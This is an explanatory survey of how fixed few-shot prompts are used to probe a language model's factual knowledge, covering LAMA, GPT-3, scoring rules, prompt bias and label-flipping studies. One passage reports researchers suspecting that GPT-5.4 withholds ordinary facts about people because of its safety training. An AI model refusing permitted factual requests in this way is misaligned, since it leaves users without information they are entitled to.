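# Eliciting a language model's knowledge with fixed few-shot prompts, and how faithfully the answers reflect what it holds

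## What is fixed few-shot prompting, and what would it mean for a model to hold knowledge?

Fixed few-shot prompting is a method for testing what a language model knows without changing the model. A tester puts a few solved examples before a new question and takes what the model writes next as its answer. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gives a short example: "Great Britain's capital is London. Japan's capital is Tokyo. China's capital is". Each solved example is called a demonstration, and the demonstrations and the open question together form a few-shot prompt. The prompt is fixed if the tester writes or samples the demonstrations once and uses them unchanged for every test item, without tuning them on answers.

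Few-shot tests are still in regular use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026), a Chinese developer's technical report, compares three models in a table with a column for the number of examples in the prompt. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions with lists as answers, has a five-example mode, but its main test of 34 models used no examples.

It is harder to tell what the scores measure, because a model can answer correctly by guessing or by using a hint in the examples, without having learned the fact in training. It can also get a question wrong because the question was badly worded, even if it did learn the fact.

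### How a language model produces an answer

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It takes text in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these steps:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = ∏ₜ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

To get each factor, the network turns the input into vectors called hidden states, one layer after another. It computes the output probabilities from the last hidden state, h, as softmax(Wh + b), where softmax converts a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. W and b are among the model's weights, which are all the numbers that training adjusts. The weights don't change while the model answers questions. So a fact from training has to be in the weights, the question comes in through the input, and the hidden states combine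 the two.

Some older models, such as Google's BERT (2018), instead fill in a masked word anywhere in a sentence, using the words on both sides. The first factual tests relied heavily on BERT, so many of the early results come from models of this kind.

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Most then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Without this further training, a base model given only a question may well continue with another question, as a quiz sheet would. Demonstrations avoid this by making the wanted answer the natural continuation.

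*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) popularised the term "in-context learning" for this adaptation to examples in the input, with no change to the model's weights. The paper left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from its training. This difference matters a good deal when the task is to recall facts.

### One fact, asked three ways

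Factual tests usually start from triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Einstein, birth year, 1879). A template puts the relation into words and leaves a gap for the subject, as in "X was born in".

Khan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, tested Llama2-7B on one such fact, that the physicist Peter Grünberg was born in 1939, using several forms of prompt. Given only the template "Peter Grünberg was born in", the model continued with "Munich in 1939 and obtained". This includes the year, but the template didn't specify whether a year or a place should follow. The researchers then put two demonstrations with the same wording in front, one giving Einstein's birth year and the other the chemist Brian Kobilka's, and the model gave 1939 immediately.

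An algorithm, rather than a person, produces a learned prompt. For Grünberg, the prompt would keep the name and replace "was born in" with whatever the algorithm had found or trained using other people's birth years. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, give examples for country of citizenship. One search method produced a prompt containing "badminton pieces internationally representing". Their own method puts a few trained vectors, instead of words, between the subject's name and the gap.

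In all three forms the model completes a fact. The other common kind of test gives the model a complete statement and has it judge whether the statement is true or false. Brown and colleagues scored two-way tasks by naming the options "True" and "False" and comparing the probabilities the model gave them. Random guessing gets about half the judgements right on a balanced set of statements, but it almost never completes a fact, because the vocabulary has thousands of options. Judging is also easier because the model doesn't have to produce the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found a related gap with multiple-choice questions. When asked for the subject of a fact instead of the object, models had trouble producing the answer but no special trouble picking it from a list.

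### From LAMA to GPT-3

The practice goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). Its benchmark, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), turned existing collections of facts into fill-in-the-blank sentences. The largest part, T-REx, covers 41 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with at most 1,000 facts for each. The researchers wrote one template per relation by hand, restricted the answers to single tokens, and had every model rank the same vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens. A model scored a point if it ranked the correct token first, which the paper defined as knowing the fact.

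BERT-large answered 32.3% of T-REx correctly. That was close to the 33.8% scored by a conventional system that extracts facts from text, even though that system was given sentences known to contain the answers. It was also not very far above the 22.0% scored by always naming each relation's most frequent object. BERT-large's accuracy varied widely by type of relation, with 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as capital cities and 24.3% on relations where both sides can have several partners.

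LAMA used no demonstrations. Those came into general use with GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2020. They tested it on general-knowledge questions with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy went from 64.3% to 68.0% to 71.2%. On WebQuestions it went from 14.4% to 25.3% to 41.5%. (Strictly speaking, these prompts were not fixed, since the team drew new examples at random for each test question.)

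GPT-3's weights were the same in all three WebQuestions conditions, so the extra 27 points cannot come from extra stored facts. Either the question alone failed to bring out much of what GPT-3 held, or the examples made guessing easier. Brown and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, suggesting that the questions, or the style of the expected answers, were unlike GPT-3's training data.

*How to Query Language Models?* (Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann, 2021) then tested demonstrations on LAMA itself. Its motivating example was the footballer Manuel Neuer, who "plays for" both Bayern Munich and Germany. Putting "Ronaldo plays for Portugal" before the question makes it clear that the question is about countries. Ten demonstrations with subjects similar to the question's subject raised BERT-large's score on T-REx to 44.8%. On Google-RE, the part of LAMA about where and when people were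 born and died, the same method lowered the score from 10.5% to 7.0%.

### The lower-bound argument

Petroni and colleagues argued that their scores were a lower bound on what a model holds, because their hand-written templates were not the best possible. They compared this to querying an ordinary database, which stores a relation under one name. If the relation is stored as "works-for", a search for "is-working-for" returns nothing, even though the fact is there.

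*How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which rewording a prompt changes the top answer. Asked to complete "DirectX is developed by", BERT ranked Intel first and the correct answer, Microsoft, second. With "created by" in place of "developed by", Microsoft came first. Microsoft's log probability had barely changed, from −2.21 to −2.23, while Intel's had fallen from −1.06 to −2.30. Judged only by its top answer, BERT would count as knowing the fact with the second prompt but not with the first.

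Let S be the set of facts stored in the weights and R the set of facts that the model gets right under some prompt. If every right answer must have come from the weights, then R lies inside S, and the number of right answers cannot exceed the number of stored facts. A wrong answer doesn't show that the fact is missing from S. Better prompts can therefore only raise the estimate towards the true number of stored facts.

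This reasoning depends on the premise that the answer could have come only from what the model stores about this particular fact. Zhong and colleagues illustrate the intuition with poets, where learning that Dante was born in Florence should not help to predict John Donne's birthplace. That is probably true of those two, but other answers can be guessed without knowing the particular fact. In their data, 72% of the objects for the relation "continent" are Antarctica, and the name "Chevrolet Impala" includes the car's maker.

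This leaves two possible errors. Overcounting is crediting a model with knowledge that came from the prompt or from a guess, and undercounting is missing knowledge that the model holds but does not give in its answers. The lower-bound argument allows for undercounting but assumes there is no overcounting. The two errors change the score in opposite directions, so they can cancel out. Suppose a model stores 40 of 100 facts, gives 30 of them in its answers, and correctly guesses 10 that it does not store. Its score of 40% matches the share it stores, even though a quarter of its correct answers were guesses.

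An example from Adolphs and colleagues shows both errors. Rodmarton is a village in England. Given "Rodmarton is a", BERT-large ranked "farmer" first, at 3.9%, and "businessman" second. With "Nantmor is a village" in front, it gave "village" 75.5%. The bare template may well have undercounted BERT's knowledge, since nothing in it indicates that Rodmarton is a place. But the second prompt contains the answer. A fairer trial used a demonstration about an airport, and the top two guesses were then "town" at 16.9% and "village" at 14.7%. Adolphs and colleagues take this as proof that BERT knew what kind of thing Rodmarton is. That seems too strong, because once the demonstration has hinted at a place, BERT could guess "town" or "village" just from an English name ending in "-ton".

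A prompt can also hint at the answer without containing it. Khan and colleagues give the example of using "is elected" for the relation between a person and a position, which rules out professors. A prompt can also favor certain answers regardless of the subject, which is known as prompt bias. Names can hint at the answer too. Zhong and colleagues report that BERT-base scored 31.1% on T-REx with LAMA's original templates, but 21.8% on a version that leaves out questions whose names give the answer away. Always answering with the most common object scores 23.8% on that version. The drop doesn't show exactly how many answers were guesses, because removing questions changes the mix of those that remain. Still, these figures make it hard to treat the original 31.1% as a lower bound on what the model knows.

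### Three senses of "the model knows"

So far, we have said a model "knows" a fact if it gives the correct answer, as Petroni and colleagues do. Most philosophers would require more. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares five standard philosophical definitions with the way researchers test language models. Some of these definitions explicitly exclude lucky guesses, because a guess is not a belief, or not a justified one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that no theory of knowledge is universally accepted. To interpret test results, we only need to distinguish three working senses of "knows".

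In the weakest sense, a model holds a piece of knowledge if it answers correctly for at least one wording of the question. Fierro and colleagues observe that LAMA's definition requires only this, and they show why it is unsatisfying. A model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg, which leaves it unclear whether the model knows the capital.

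In a more demanding sense, a model holds a fact only if it answers correctly however the question is worded. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) formalizes this distinction with a probability threshold of more than one half. Knowledge is prompt-agnostic if the right answer clears the threshold under every wording, unanswerable if it clears it under none, and prompt-sensitive otherwise. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, counts a fact as present in the weights if at least one wording can verify it.

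Calderon and colleagues built their test on the same contrast. They treat a fact as encoded, meaning stored in the weights, if the model can reproduce it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They treat it as known only if the model also answers four separate questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. Recall means producing an encoded fact in answer to a question. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encode 95–98% of the facts in the benchmark, but without reasoning first they fail to recall 25–33%.

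The same few-shot score can therefore underestimate how many facts a model stores and overestimate how many it knows robustly, meaning under every wording. If the lower-bound premise holds, the model stores at least as many facts as it answers correctly under one fixed prompt. The number it gets right under every wording cannot be higher than that, because the fixed prompt is one of the wordings. The score directly measures elicited knowledge, which is what the answers show under a given prompt and scoring rule.

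In the remaining sense, a model knows a fact if someone can read the fact from its internals rather than from its answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give good reasons for looking there. A generated answer depends on how the software picks tokens from the output probabilities, and because it picks them one at a time, a model can write out a wrong answer while giving a correct one higher probability overall. They therefore score many candidate answers, both from the output probabilities and with a hidden-state probe, a small classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's hidden states. If the probe ranks the answers better than any score based on output probabilities, they call the difference hidden knowledge. But the probe learns from labelled answers, so it too may overcount what the model knows, since some of what it appears to read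 from the model may come from the labels.

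## How is a few-shot knowledge test built and scored?

A few-shot test uses only the text that goes into a model and the probabilities that come out. The tester chooses a relation, such as birth year, and collects facts of that kind, usually from a database like Wikidata. Some facts become demonstrations and the others become test questions. No fact may be used as both, because the model could then copy the answer from the prompt. The tester joins the demonstrations into one text, adds the subject of a test fact at the end, and reads what the model predicts next.

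The tester's choices about how to write the demonstrations, how many to include, and what counts as a correct answer can all change the score. Wu, Khan and colleagues, who ran the test on Peter Grünberg's birth year, worked through these choices on a large scale.

### A prompt with no template

Wu and colleagues leave out the template. Their prompt lists subjects and objects of a single relation, with spaces between them, and ends with a new subject: "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". If xᵢ and yᵢ are the subject and object of demonstration i, and x is the new subject, the input for relation r is

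σ(x, r) = x₁ y₁ x₂ y₂ … xₙ yₙ x

Nothing in this prompt names the relation, so the model has to infer it from the pairs.

The researchers used a list of pairs instead of templates for several reasons. The words of a template can hint at the answer, as "is elected" does for political offices. The score also depends on how well the model understands the template's wording, as well as on its factual knowledge. A template that works well for one model may work badly for another, whereas the same list of pairs can be used with any model.

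The format had a forerunner. In 2021 Adolphs and colleagues replaced the template with an arrow, which they took from the GPT-3 paper. After "Totopara → village", "The argument → album" and "Tisza → river", BERT-large ranked "village" first for the English village of Rodmarton, at 21.4%. (One of these demonstrations contains the answer, as the "Nantmor" prompt did.)

Without a template, short prompts are ambiguous. When Wu and colleagues gave Llama2-7B the single pair "Albert Einstein 1879" and then Grünberg's name, the model continued with 2007, the year Grünberg won the Nobel Prize. With four pairs, it gave 1939, his year of birth. Two pairs were enough when the prompt included the words "was born in".

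To see how many pairs a prompt needs, the researchers tested several models on the birth years of 900 Nobel laureates, using five random draws of pairs. With more pairs, accuracy rose and varied less between draws. The more accurate models needed fewer pairs to approach their accuracy with 50, but the researchers used 50 for every model. With long lists, accuracy also held up well when some pairs named fictitious people, but not when some gave real laureates the wrong birth year.

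### Two scoring rules

Wu and colleagues score the output in two ways. In open generation, the model writes a set number of tokens, k, and the answer counts as correct if the right object appears among them. In multiple choice, the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each of 100 candidate objects and takes the most probable as the model's answer. The 99 wrong candidates are objects of other facts with the same relation, so a random pick is right 1% of the time.

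Many objects are longer than one token. If object y consists of the tokens y⁽¹⁾ to y⁽ᵐ⁾, its probability after the prompt σ is the product

P(y | σ) = P(y⁽¹⁾ | σ) × P(y⁽²⁾ | σ, y⁽¹⁾) × … × P(y⁽ᵐ⁾ | σ, y⁽¹⁾, …, y⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾)

This frees the test from LAMA's restriction to single-token answers.

The two rules can disagree about the same model and the same fact. Suppose the relation is place of birth, the prompt ends with "Benjamin Franklin", and the right answer is Boston. All the probabilities in this table are invented for illustration:

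| Candidate | First token | Second token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.30 | none | 0.30 |
| New York | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Philadelphia | 0.20 | none | 0.20 |
| New Haven | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

If the software always takes the likeliest next token, the model writes "New" and then "York", which is wrong under open generation. "New" is the likeliest first token only because several city names share it. Under multiple choice, the model's answer is the option with the highest product of token probabilities. That option is Boston, so the answer is right.

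Open generation can also count a wrong answer as correct, because a base model tends to continue the list after giving an answer. Llama2-7B, for instance, followed Grünberg's 1939 with a comma and the start of another laureate's name. If the imaginary model wrote "New York" and then added "Samuel Adams Boston", a large enough k would include "Boston", and the rule would count the answer about Franklin as correct. Wu and colleagues say that the choice of k affects results significantly, and they use multiple choice for most of their experiments.

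String matching can also mark a correct answer wrong because it is worded differently from the reference answer. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, checked 150 responses from a Qwen3-14B model, some of them after further training, to questions from TriviaQA and a second question set. One annotator reviewed them all, starting from labels that ChatGPT had proposed. The annotator judged 40 of the 62 responses that exact matching had marked wrong to be correct, and agreed with all 64 that it had marked right. Exact matching therefore only undercounted correct answers in this sample, which the team did not draw to estimate an overall error rate.

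### What multiple choice leaves open

Multiple choice avoids string matching, but its result depends on the candidates. With 100 candidates, the right object only has to be more probable than the other 99. It can meet that condition with a probability of 0.1%, even though the model would then almost never write it. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, varied the number of candidates for relations with 60 possible answers, and accuracy fell as they added more. A score from a test with five options is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would do with 100.

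Longer names are also at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one. Some researchers compensate by averaging the log-probability over tokens, as *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) does with five candidates per fact. In the Franklin example, averaging over the answer's tokens would change the winner from Boston to New York, which would score about 0.47 (the square root of 0.22) against Boston's 0.30. Neither method is correct in principle. Kissling and colleagues compared them on template sentences without demonstrations and kept the sum of log-probabilities, because averaging made accuracy considerably worse.

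The tester can even score the whole text instead of only the answer. *BEAR* (2024), the benchmark that Kissling and colleagues used, explains why this gives the same ranking. With t for the template and a for a candidate answer,

log P(a | t) = log P(a, t) − log P(t)

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it cannot change their order. This also holds for a few-shot prompt if every candidate follows identical demonstrations.

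The top candidate's share of the probability can overstate how likely it is to be correct, so a candidate with 90% may be wrong much more often than one time in ten. Kissling and colleagues converted the scores of all candidates into probabilities that add up to one and compared the top probability with actual accuracy. The two differed by about 45 percentage points on average for BERT-base and about 8 for Gemma-7B. Most models were overconfident.

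A plain accuracy score also takes nothing off for a wrong guess. Terven and colleagues used a rule that does. For a chosen threshold τ between 0 and 1, a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

so it pays to answer only when p is above τ. They gave Qwen3-14B a prompt with two fixed demonstrations that stated the threshold. Before any further training, the model answered 79% of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong. By ordinary accuracy that is a score of about 45%. By the penalised rule, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, it is −0.14, which is worse than declining every question. The penalty can't show which of the correct answers were lucky guesses, but it does show how much of the model's answering was unjustified.

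### Forty-nine models and 20,000 facts

For their main study, Wu and colleagues took 50 relations from T-REx that had at least 500 facts and 100 different objects each. They set aside 5,000 facts for demonstrations and tested on 20,000 others. The 49 open models ranged from Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters, to Mixtral-8×22B. Under multiple choice, Pythia-70M got 33% right and Llama2-70B got 85%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, except in the OPT family.

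Averages for single relations ranged from 99% for publication dates to 12% for "student of". The 99% is suspicious because dates of birth, which seem no harder to learn, averaged 67%. Perhaps the names of some works include the year, or the wrong candidates are easy to rule out. Either would let models answer correctly without having stored the facts.

The researchers also compared their list of pairs with templates, using four models (Mistral-7B, Llama-7B, Falcon-7B and Pythia-12B) and 12 relations. The templates came from Jiang and colleagues, who had some written by people and mined others automatically from text. These are the average accuracies:

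| Prompt | Open generation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 subject-object pairs, no template | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Human-written template, no demonstrations | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Mined template, no demonstrations | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The pairs beat human-written templates by 16 points in open generation but only 7 in multiple choice. More than half of the 16 points seems to come from getting the model to answer in the right form, which multiple choice already ensures. The advantage over mined templates is nearly the same in open generation (29 points) and multiple choice (28), so those templates apparently failed to convey the question at all.

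The templates make this easy to believe. The team drew up to three of each kind per relation at random, and some are very poor. One mined template asks for a country's capital by putting "rock band from" after the country's name, and another asks for a manufacturer with "cedar point". Some of the human-written ones fit their relations no better, such as "means" for a person's native language and "is represented by music label" for a product's manufacturer. Low scores with these prompts are weak evidence of what the model would answer with a well-chosen template.

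A more basic problem is that the comparison changes two things at once, since the prompts without a template had 50 demonstrations and the prompts with a template had none. The researchers therefore ran another test with templates added to the 50 demonstration pairs. With demonstrations in both conditions, the plain space did about as well as the templates, and better for some models.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the template adds little once the model has enough correct pairs. This suggests that most of the improvement in the main comparison came from the demonstrations and not from removing the template. They ran this check on only one relation, the original broadcaster of a programme, and only with multiple choice, so it is unclear whether the result holds for more ambiguous relations.

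Assistant-tuned models scored lower. In 12 of 13 comparisons between a base model and a version tuned to follow instructions or chat, the tuned version got fewer facts right. The size of the drop varied a great deal:

| Base model | Base accuracy | Accuracy after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.749 | 0.511 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.793 | 0.639 and 0.750 (two versions) |
| Llama2-70B | 0.846 | 0.739 |
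| Mixtral-8×7B | 0.832 | 0.835 and 0.817 (two versions) |

Wu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of latent knowledge, meaning knowledge embedded in the weights. Tuning might damage stored facts, but it might instead make the model worse at continuing a bare list of names and dates, which looks nothing like the conversations developers use for tuning. In that case, the test would underestimate how much the model still stores. The accuracy figures fit both explanations, so a fair comparison between base and tuned models would need more than one prompt format.

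### Scoring a true-or-false judgement

True-or-false tests can use demonstrations too. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), one reads "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'. This statement is: FALSE". The prompt ends with a new statement and the words "This statement is:". The usual score is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answer words:

z = log P(True | σ) − log P(False | σ)

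If z is positive, the model favours "True". The same score can also be written as a share of the probability that the two words have between them:

P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the model gives "True" a probability of 0.02 and "False" 0.01, and spreads the remaining 0.97 over other words. Comparing the two probabilities gives z = 0.69 and a share of 67% for "True". The 0.02 alone would make the model look almost certain that the statement is false, but it is low mostly because the model was unlikely to answer with either word.

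Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measured how much the comparison helps. They scored about 48,700 statements in eight languages with 12 base models and their tuned versions. They then measured the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In English, scoring by the probability of "True" alone reached 0.618, and scoring by its share against "False" reached 0.744. Averaged over all eight languages, the figures were 0.591 and 0.694.

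The comparison does not remove prompt bias. If a prompt makes "True" more likely regardless of the statement, z will be positive for many false statements too. *The Geometry of Truth* handles this by moving the cut-off until half the statements count as true, which raised accuracy by a few points but requires knowing that about half of them are true. The study also tried different numbers and samples of demonstrations and kept the best-performing ones, so its prompts were not strictly fixed. Even with these advantages, few-shot prompting was a "surprisingly weak baseline" compared with hidden-state probes.

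The answer words can also be letters. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses six demonstrations in which A stands for correct and B for incorrect, and computes the same share.

Terven and colleagues used 500 labelled answers to fit a formula that converts z into a probability of being correct. On TriviaQA, the average squared error of the probabilities fell from 0.314 to 0.189. (Always saying 50% would give 0.25.) The formula did not change how z ranked the answers, so labels of this kind can correct a model's stated confidence without making z better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

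Srey and colleagues also tried reversing the question. They left out the verdict and compared how likely the model was to produce the statement after a description of factual statements and after a description of non-factual ones. In English this scored 0.778, slightly better than comparing "True" with "False", but the two methods scored almost the same over the eight languages. Both did worse on tuned models with a chat format than on base models. The reversed question's score fell from 0.736 to 0.652, and the score for comparing "True" with "False" fell further. Lower scores after assistant training are therefore not limited to lists of pairs.

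### Letting the model choose the facts

In all of these tests, someone decides in advance which facts to ask about. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, tried to avoid this by having GPT-4.1 list what it knew, using prompts with instructions but no demonstrations. They first asked for every fact about the engineer Vannevar Bush, written as triples. They then asked the same about each new name in the answers, and continued this way for ten rounds. The process took 18 days, cost about $14,000 and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities.

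Only 43% of those entities are in Wikidata, so a test built from Wikidata triples could not have covered the rest. Most of the rest are probably real, since a check of a sample found independent evidence for 85% of the entities. The collection also shows broad patterns. For example, it usually records a marriage under only one spouse. Hu and colleagues connect this with the "Reversal Curse" that Berglund and colleagues described in 2024, in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A".

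Listing also produces many errors. In an automatic web check of 1,000 sampled triples, 75.5% were judged true, 19.5% false, and the rest plausible but unconfirmed. Hu and colleagues could not count what the model left out.

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, added such a count. For each entity, they collected a Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, then extracted facts from the article and from snippets of the web pages. Another language model judged how many of the listed facts the documents supported (precision) and how many of the extracted facts the tested model had listed (recall). In their main experiment, they gave 20 models the same kind of request about 500 randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects. GPT-5.4 had the best overall balance, with 67% precision and 26% recall. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, at 83%, but only 9% recall. No model's recall exceeded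 35%.

The researchers also asked three of the models about 100 things that do not exist, such as the "Valdora Strait". They instructed the models in the prompt to return an empty list for unknown subjects, but GPT-5.4 produced facts for 22 of the 100, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43, and Llama 4 Scout for 91. A fixed list of questions about real people and places would not reveal this behaviour, because every question has a true answer.

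Low recall, however, is weak evidence that a model lacks the facts. The documents may contain details the model never learned, and the model may leave out facts it could have given. When Giordano and Razniewski requested more facts, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 21% to 27%, but its precision fell from 66% to between 52% and 55%. A higher reasoning effort setting raised Claude Opus 4.6's recall from 17% to 31% and reduced the number of subjects with no facts listed from 90 to 15. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, compared with at most 16 in any other category, and the researchers suspect that its safety training makes it withhold facts about people. They did not follow up with direct questions, which might have elicited some of the missing facts.

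## What do the examples in the prompt contribute?

Examples alone raised GPT-3's score on WebQuestions by 27 points, and Wu, Khan and colleagues could leave out the template once their prompts contained 50 example pairs. Whether such gains reveal more of what a model knows depends on what the examples gave it. An example can show the answer's format, the type of answer expected, or which question is being asked, or it can supply new information.

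When asked for Grünberg's birth year with two examples in front of the template, Llama2-7B gave a year rather than a place (type) and gave it at once (format). But type alone does not rule out 2007, the year he won the Nobel Prize. The right year depends on which question is being asked (identity). New information would be anything the model had not stored, such as the birth year itself or an invented rule for relabelling years.

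One example often supplies several of these at once. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the opening "Albert Einstein was", which a model could complete with "German" or with a profession. Only a profession fits if the prompt begins with examples that describe Tesla as an inventor, Newton as a mathematician and Marie Curie as a chemist.

The examples can show the answer's format, its type and which question is being asked. This helps the model identify what the tester wants, but the answer still has to come from the model's weights or from a guess. If the examples also contain new information, they can supply the answer itself.

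### Ten examples for BERT

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, isolated the effect of type in an experiment on BERT-large. For each question in the T-REx part of LAMA, they put ten random examples of the same relation before the hand-written template. They excluded examples whose object was the right answer, so BERT could not copy it. The share of questions for which BERT ranked the right answer first rose from 30.36% to 36.23%. The examples helped on 11.81% of questions and hurt on 5.94%.

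The researchers then identified the type of answer each relation takes. They traced the relation's objects up through Wikidata's categories, for instance from Chicago to "big city" to "city", and chose the narrowest category that covered more than 80% of the objects. This let them rank the right answer among candidates of its own type as well as among all candidates.

In an invented case, suppose BERT ranks its candidates for a person's birthplace in the order "1955", "poverty", "Boston", "Chicago". If the examples in the prompt push down the two that are not cities, Boston moves from third place to first. The order of the two cities hasn't changed, so BERT's answer is now right if the person was born in Boston but still wrong if the person was born in Chicago.

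Adding examples to the prompt raised the right answer's rank among answers of the same type for 33% of questions, left it unchanged for 35% and lowered it for 31%. The mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by that rank), which would be 1 if the right answer always came first, went from 0.491 to 0.494. If the examples had helped BERT retrieve particular facts, the right answer's rank should have risen far more often than it fell. BERT's improvement therefore came from recognising the type of answer required.

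Here are five of the eight relations on which accuracy rose by more than ten points:

| Relation | Gain in answers of the right type (points) | Gain in right answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 99.2 | 12.0 |
| Country of citizenship | 84.2 | 43.4 |
| Work location | 70.6 | 26.1 |
| Continent | 51.2 | 10.9 |
| Religion | 34.9 | 33.2 |

The template for citizenship, "X is Y citizen", scored zero without examples, presumably because "French" fits the sentence but the accepted answer is "France". That score clearly understated what the model knew. For employers, adding examples took BERT from almost never naming a business to almost always naming one, but it still usually named the wrong one.

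Knowing the answer's type also makes guessing easier, since there are only a handful of continents, for example, to choose from. Even the ranking of candidates within a type may depend little on the subject, because Cao and colleagues found strong prompt bias in BERT's answers. So the extra six points could come from a mixture of stored facts and better guesses.

The examples also made some answers worse. The right answer's rank among answers of the same type changed for nearly two thirds of questions, and it fell about as often as it rose. In the relations that improved most, when BERT's answer went from right to wrong, the wrong answer was mostly of the same type, so ten facts about other people can apparently change its answer from the right city to a wrong one.

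This experiment can't show how well examples identify a question, because the template already specified the question. It also covers only fill-in-the-blank models. RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, gave the same main results, but the researchers left GPT-style models for later work.

### Do the examples have to be right?

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six models, the largest of them GPT-3, on up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. They then replaced every example's label with a random one from the possible labels, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". This lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

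Other changes generally hurt performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method. When the prompt listed only texts or only labels, the models did about as well as with no examples, or worse. The models apparently took the format, the possible labels and the kind of text from the examples, and classified the reviews using what they had learned in pretraining.

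Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition. In their definition, the prediction depends on the example inputs and the example labels, but not on which label goes with which input:

p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Task learning, by contrast, means learning a new mapping between inputs and labels from the example pairs. To measure it, researchers replaced the real labels with numbers, letters or symbols and changed which category each one stood for with every test question, so the model could work out what "1" meant only from the pairs.

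They ran both tests on 16 classification datasets with models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models got larger and prompts got longer. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about ten points when given eight examples. Accuracy with arbitrary symbols was poor in small models and rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with arbitrary symbols as with the real labels.

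Pan and colleagues also found that the performance gap between correct and random labels grows with model size and the number of examples. Most of the experiments by Min and colleagues used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, where the gap is small. Even in those experiments, some losses from random labels were larger than the reported averages, including nearly 14 points for one model on a set of financial news sentences.

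Random labels are also a fairly mild test, since about half of them are still correct when there are two options. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed every label. Small models barely changed their answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was mostly following the reversed labels. Google's instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models never fell clearly below 50%, while the PaLM models without this tuning went as low as 31%. Instruction tuning doesn't guarantee that a model will resist reversed labels, though, because OpenAI had also tuned text-davinci-002 to follow instructions.

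Inverting the labels in the examples also affects newer small models. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a sentiment test. It scored 90.4% with no examples, 92.5% with eight correctly labeled examples, and 47.4% when the labels on the eight examples were inverted. At 47.4%, the model was not consistently following either its original label mapping or the inverted one.

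Defining the categories in a prompt only partly protects against wrong labels in the examples. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, had models sort reports of political violence in Pakistan, using prompts that defined each category and gave 20 labelled examples. They then reassigned labels in the examples without changing the definitions or the texts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Mistral-7B's score fell from 0.774 to 0.455 and Llama-3.3-70B's from 0.806 to 0.430. With reassigned labels and no definitions, the scores were only slightly lower, at 0.407 and 0.402.

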